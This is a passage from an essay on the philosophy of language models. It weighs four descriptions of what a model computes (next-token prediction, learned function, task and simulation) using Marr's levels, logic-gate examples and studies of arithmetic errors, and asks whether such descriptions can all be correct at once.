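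The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but two capability indices kept to their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR explains this with the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. If so, two models could predict a given text equally well, but one could get much further with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. This would fit the distinction between the learned function, which covers one forward pass, and the loop that produces a whole reply.

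A lower loss can even accompany a worse answer. Suppose a model gives four options in a quiz the following probabilities before and after further training:

| | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.80, because it depends only on the correct option. But a program that always picks the most likely option now gets the question wrong. The loss can also make a model look far less capable than it is. Ivanov observes that a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss and could still be arbitrarily capable.

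The acceleration in OpenAI's loss should also be interpreted cautiously, because the data cover only 13 models from one company. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for this. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.25. If the word is a single token, the loss is 1.39 per token, but if it is two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is 0.69 per token, even though the prediction is equally good. Companies therefore can't compare their raw figures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, since each company uses its own data and units.

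Even if the acceleration is real, its cause is uncertain. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up, and we shouldn't expect it to continue at the same rate.

### Usually right but not reliably

A model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's estimates vary when it is asked repeatedly for the probability of the same event, and that they vary most when their average is neither very high nor very low. People's estimates show the same pattern. Asking each question only once would not reveal this variation.

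Two very different models could get the same score on such a test. Suppose one has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each try, so it gets a question right five times in a row 86% of the time. The other always gives the same answer to the same words, but for 14% of the questions it fails on one of five wordings. It also averages 97% on a single try and gets all five wordings right for 86% of the questions.

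We could reasonably say that the first model has the ability but sometimes slips. If it answered each question five times and we took the majority answer, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Repetition wouldn't help the second model, because its learned function gives the wrong answer when a question is worded in certain ways.

As McCoy and colleagues predicted, GPT-4 made far more errors when the correct answer was improbable, so these errors were more like the second model's.

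If the models are predictors, such unreliability hardly matters. Giving the right answer a probability of 97% instead of 100% adds only 0.03 to the loss at that point, so pretraining does little to correct it. If we look only at the learned function, the model that fails on certain wordings computes a different function from the one that always gives the right answers, but it hasn't made a mistake.

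If the model's job is to do tasks for people, whether being right 97% of the time is good enough depends on the task. It may be fine for someone who wants ideas and can discard the bad ones. But an agent that has a 97% chance of getting each step right will complete a 20-step task without error only about 54% of the time.

On the simulation view, we have to ask whether the Assistant would make these mistakes. A person answering hundreds of easy questions might well get 3% of them wrong, so a model that simulates people could do the same. But a person who can answer an easy question wouldn't usually get it wrong every time it was worded in a particular way, so errors like the second model's probably come from the network rather than from the Assistant character.

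## Whether one system can have several correct descriptions

If a model answers "What is 347 × 28?" with 9,616, it has failed at the task, but it may have predicted the text well, and it has certainly computed its learned function. A monist thinks only one of these judgments can be based on the correct description of the model, while a pluralist thinks several descriptions can be correct at once. Pluralism can mean at least four things, some much easier to accept than others.

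### Four kinds of pluralism

Two descriptions of a system may answer different questions. Zednik treats Marr's levels as questions about what a system does and why, how it does it, and where in the system each step happens. Saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line because the next word won't fit describes what it does, and the rotating curves describe how, so the two accounts are compatible. "Why" can also cover more than one question. The loss helps explain how a model became good at multiplication, while customer demand explains why a company keeps selling the model.

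Descriptions may also apply to different stages of training and use. "It predicts web text" can be true of a base model but false of the assistant that developers make from it, because post-training changes the weights.

Sometimes the descriptions apply to different units, such as one forward pass, a whole conversation or a product. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum, and its few errors came from not using the script or from miscopying the result. The description "adds long numbers reliably" is therefore roughly true of the product that includes the code tool, but false of the network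 alone.

Even without tools, the choice of unit matters. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right, and 100% when the researchers inserted a count from 1 to 100 before the answer. The count contains no information about the product, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute.

The most controversial possibility is that two descriptions compete and no fact settles which is right. The frog's nerve cell, which might represent flies or food, could be an example. A monist can accept the other kinds of pluralism with little change to their view, but not this one.

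### Where one level ends and another begins

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds Marr's levels useful but calls them a leaky abstraction when applied to language models. Programmers use this term for a simplification that doesn't fully hide the details underneath. Angelou argues that where we draw the line between levels tends to be a choice that we have to defend. Assigning descriptions to different levels may therefore not keep them from competing.

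For example, "the algorithm" could mean gradient descent, which produces the weights, or the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The line between the computational and algorithmic levels can blur too, because researchers now ask for the optimal way to run an algorithm, such as how many tokens a model should write before answering. Asking what is optimal is a computational-level kind of question, but Marr placed the algorithm one level down.

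GPT-5's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues found that the model added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three. How a system represents numbers belongs to Marr's middle level, but here the representation affects which sums the model gets right, and therefore what it computes.

Bechtel and Shagrir argue for keeping the levels distinct because each offers a perspective that the others lack. Angelou could agree that these perspectives are useful, since Angelou's paper ends with a pragmatist proposal for studying these models. But if Angelou's argument is right, saying that two descriptions are at different levels is not enough to settle a dispute.

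McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, had already given a reason why the lines are hard to draw. The word "level" combines two different changes, one of grain, from a whole system to its parts, and one of context, from what a part does by itself to what it contributes to something larger. In a carburettor, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if below them. Calling it a choke takes its surroundings into account but still describes only the valve, not a bigger piece of the engine.

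Moving from a forward pass to a whole reply is a change of grain, but prediction and task can differ in context alone. Suppose the network gives "9,716" a probability of 0.98 in a single forward pass. If a researcher is measuring how surprising a worksheet is, this probability is a forecast of the worksheet. If a program prints the most likely token for a customer, it uses the same probability to choose an answer. It is therefore misleading to think of the task as simply a higher level than prediction. The learned function is what remains when we remove both contexts. Simulation usually involves a change of grain as well, because we can recognise a character only over a stretch of text.

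McClamrock thought that research had to determine how many levels a system has, and that we could ask Marr's kinds of questions at each one. A language model could then have several descriptions like those at Marr's top level, the computational level, each for units of a different size. But McClamrock warned against taking this as support for "vapid eclecticism".

### One gate, two computations

Philosophers have mostly used logic gates to discuss competing descriptions. The same gate can compute OR or AND, depending on whether high or low voltage stands for "true". Piccinini thinks this is only relabelling, which is up to the observer and doesn't change how the gate works.

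A gate with three ranges of voltage is harder to dismiss. Shagrir's *Content computation and externalism* describes a gate that emits 5 to 10 volts if both its inputs are above 5 volts, and less than 5 otherwise. Suppose that it also emits less than 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 in every remaining case. High voltage means "true" throughout, but we can draw the border between false and true in two places:

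| Inputs | Output | Border at 5 volts | Border at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 volts and 8 volts | 5 to 10 volts | True | True |
| 8 volts and 1 volt | 2.5 to 5 volts | False | True |
| 1 volt and 1 volt | Below 2.5 volts | False | False |

The gate computes AND if the border between 0 and 1 is set at 5 volts, and OR if it is set at 2.5 volts. Both descriptions are correct at the same time.

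Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, therefore separate the problem of how to group physical states into abstract ones from the problem of how to interpret those abstract states. Here, the grouping problem is where to put the border.

There are several proposals for deciding what a gate computes. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* defends a semantic view, on which a system computes partly because its states represent something. Joe Dewhurst relies on physical properties such as particular voltages. This gives a definite answer, but it seems to imply that gates running on different voltages compute different things, whereas Marr wanted a cash register and a child with a pencil to count as performing the same computation. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* appeals to teleofunction, or what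 the system is for.

The software's fixed list of tokens determines how a language model's outputs are grouped, but their interpretation is less settled. The researcher with the worksheet and the company with the customer could be running copies of the same weights. The copies may compute different things if computation depends on what the outputs represent, but they compute the same thing if it depends only on physical or formal behaviour. We already know how both copies will behave, so examining the network further wouldn't tell us which view to adopt.

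### Four descriptions of one multiplication

Some behaviour favours one description over the others. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications and examined the wrong digits in their answers. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit still had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Guessing would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. So if the model got the tens digit of 9,716 wrong, we would expect something like 9,736 rather than 9,726.

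Llama and Gemma models of similar size matched only about as often as chance. They were also trained to predict text and were given the same sums, so neither the objective nor the task explains the difference. The pattern is a property of the Qwen model's learned function. Differences in training text or tokenizers may matter, and the Llama and Gemma models were much less accurate overall. Bolton and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model tracks parity more reliably than exact digits, but they haven't yet tested this by changing its internal states.

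The four descriptions can then be compared on the same question, "What is 347 × 28?":

| Description | What the model computes | Why | What counts as an error | Behaviour it explains best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | How likely each continuation is in the training text | Pretraining rewarded low loss | Probabilities that don't match the documents | A base model adds more questions, and rare kinds of problem cause more mistakes |
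| Learned function | The probabilities that its weights produce | No reason of its own, though training explains where the weights came from | Only a fault in the hardware or software | Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits are usually odd or even as they should be |
| Task | The product, 9,716 | Somebody wants to know it | Any other answer | An assistant answers and stops, or writes a script to do the sum |
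| Simulation | What the writer or speaker would put next | Different people write different things, and developers want a helpful character | A reply that is out of character | The same model gets the sum right as a tutor and wrong as a nine-year-old |

The entries for errors don't contradict one another, because each is based on a different standard. In the same way, a sale can be a success for the salesman and a mistake by the buyer. But the last column contains claims about behaviour, and those can contradict one another.

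### When two descriptions conflict

The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web contains many pairs of numbers that fit it. The similar formula (7/5)x + 31 has no special use. A model that simply applied whatever formula the user gave it should do about equally well on both, but a predictor of web text should do better on the temperature conversion.

McCoy and colleagues tried both formulas on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It got 33% of the temperature problems right and none of the others. For example, it correctly converted 328 to 622.4, but when it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Because the two sets of problems had different answers, the researchers also ran a version in which the answers were the same. GPT-4 then got 44% of the temperature problems right and still none of the others.

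So "it applies the formula in the prompt" can't be a complete description of what GPT-4 did. Neither can "it predicts web text", because a base model might have continued with another exercise instead of an answer. We need post-training to explain why GPT-4 attempted the calculation, and pretraining to explain which calculations it was likely to get wrong.

Someone who favours the task could reply that arithmetic describes the problem, not how GPT-4 solves it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes a similar argument about people, whose minds may work like neural networks even though a system of symbols correctly describes the problems they solve. The network only has to approximate that system. The reply removes the contradiction, because a description of the problem doesn't imply that GPT-4 will be equally accurate on both formulas. But we then need another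 description to predict GPT-4's accuracy.

The prompt and the model both affect how much the descriptions conflict. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that automatically written instructions helped models most with the less common cipher shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. When a model gets nearly every problem right, as GPT-5.5 does with four-digit multiplication, both descriptions predict success, so researchers need harder or rarer problems to tell them apart.

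### Whether one description must be basic

A monist could accept that each description is useful but still argue that one is basic because it explains the others. The training objective is a popular choice because without it there would be no trained weights to describe.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that, because pretraining minimised next-token error, a model only predicts tokens and therefore can't reason. This inference leaves out post-training, and the objective is not a complete description of the system. They add that we often can't tell what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it.

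The learned function is a stronger candidate, because the weights, the token list and the program that runs them determine the probability of every reply. If we add the facts about documents, customers and characters, we can also work out whether a reply was a good prediction, a correct answer or in character. Some of Shagrir's critics argue the same way about the gate. They don't see why we should have to choose between AND and OR, because both follow from a more basic description of the gate in terms of its three voltage ranges.

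This is right about which facts follow from which. But the added facts about customers and documents aren't in the weights, and those facts explain why 9,716 is a better reply than 9,616. Similarly, someone who knew only the three voltage ranges couldn't say why an engineer had put the gate in a particular machine. The gene's-eye view of evolution has the same limitation.

We may also need the other descriptions to find a useful description of the learned function. McClamrock points out that someone who thought the heart was basically a noisemaker would study the resonant frequency of its chambers and the sounds of its valves. Gurnee and colleagues likewise knew roughly what to look for before they found the curves in Haiku. So the learned function can be basic in the sense that it fixes the outputs, even though an explanation doesn't have to begin or end with it.

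### Whether pluralism makes every description true

The other monist objection is that once we allow several descriptions, we have no way to exclude any. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost every physical system implements every finite computation if we can freely choose which of its states count as which steps. If so, even a rock multiplies, and saying that a model multiplies would be true but uninteresting.

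Researchers often test whether a network uses some algorithm by looking for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's. They then alter the network's states and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be.

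They also tried this with untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coin to", where the answer is "Ann". Untrained models can't do this, but the researchers found maps that passed the test 100% of the time. These maps were complex enough to do the computation that the model was supposed to do.

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, avoids the problem. But some networks may store information in more complicated ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even under tighter rules, a network may have several good descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that more than one part of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that more than one algorithm could match its internal states. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation,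 implementation, cognition*, similarly argues that theories strict enough to rule out everything computing everything still allow one system to implement several complex computations at once.

These results are mainly about how a system computes. What a language model computes is less open to arbitrary reinterpretation, because the token list is fixed before anyone proposes a description. For example, a model that prints 9,616 when asked to multiply 347 by 28 is wrong, because the product is 9,716. We could count its answer as correct only by deciding afterwards that the first 6 means 7.

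### What a pluralist can still reject

The philosopher Robert Cummins held that different interpretations of a system needn't compete, but that each must be systematic and not ad hoc. A pluralist can accept that rule and also require each description to specify the stage and unit it applies to.

McClamrock adds that a description must come close to what the system does under normal conditions. An adding machine that goes wrong only with astronomically large numbers is still an adder, but one that goes wrong with anything above 7 probably isn't. There may be no general rule for how close the description must be. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied wrongly, its answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which is close enough for a rough estimate but not for a supermarket bill. McClamrock also requires that a description not miss important generalisations or bury them in detail, as a table of every output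 would.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give most weight to whether a description holds for new cases. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network may implement any algorithm that some map connects it to, but they deny that every such claim explains much. In one of their examples, a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical pictures or both contain different ones. If she succeeds with shapes and faces, we might conclude that she compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results. If this is right, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, the description was wrong or too broad.

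Together with the four tests for a computational-level account, these constraints exclude a good deal:

- "An untrained network works out who received the coin" fails, because the map that supports it gives us no reason to expect correct answers to new sentences.
- "Llama-3.2-3B multiplies" fails if it means that the model can be relied on for products, since it got only 25% of Bolton and colleagues' problems right. The same claim about GPT-5.5 passes for four-digit numbers.
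- "Qwen3.5-2B imitates a writer who is bad at arithmetic" fails unless somebody can say which writers get the tens digit wrong but keep it odd or even, and then predict further mistakes from this.
- "All an assistant does is predict human text" fails because of the coin tosses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expected to go the Assistant's way.

Sometimes more than one description satisfies the constraints. For a base model, "it predicts the text" and "it simulates the writers" both do, because they have the same ideal mapping. Multiplication and a quus-like operation that differs from it only for large numbers also both satisfy the constraints if those numbers are too long to fit in the context window. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler descriptions tend to predict better. That is a reason to choose multiplication, but it doesn't show that anything in the network excludes the alternative.
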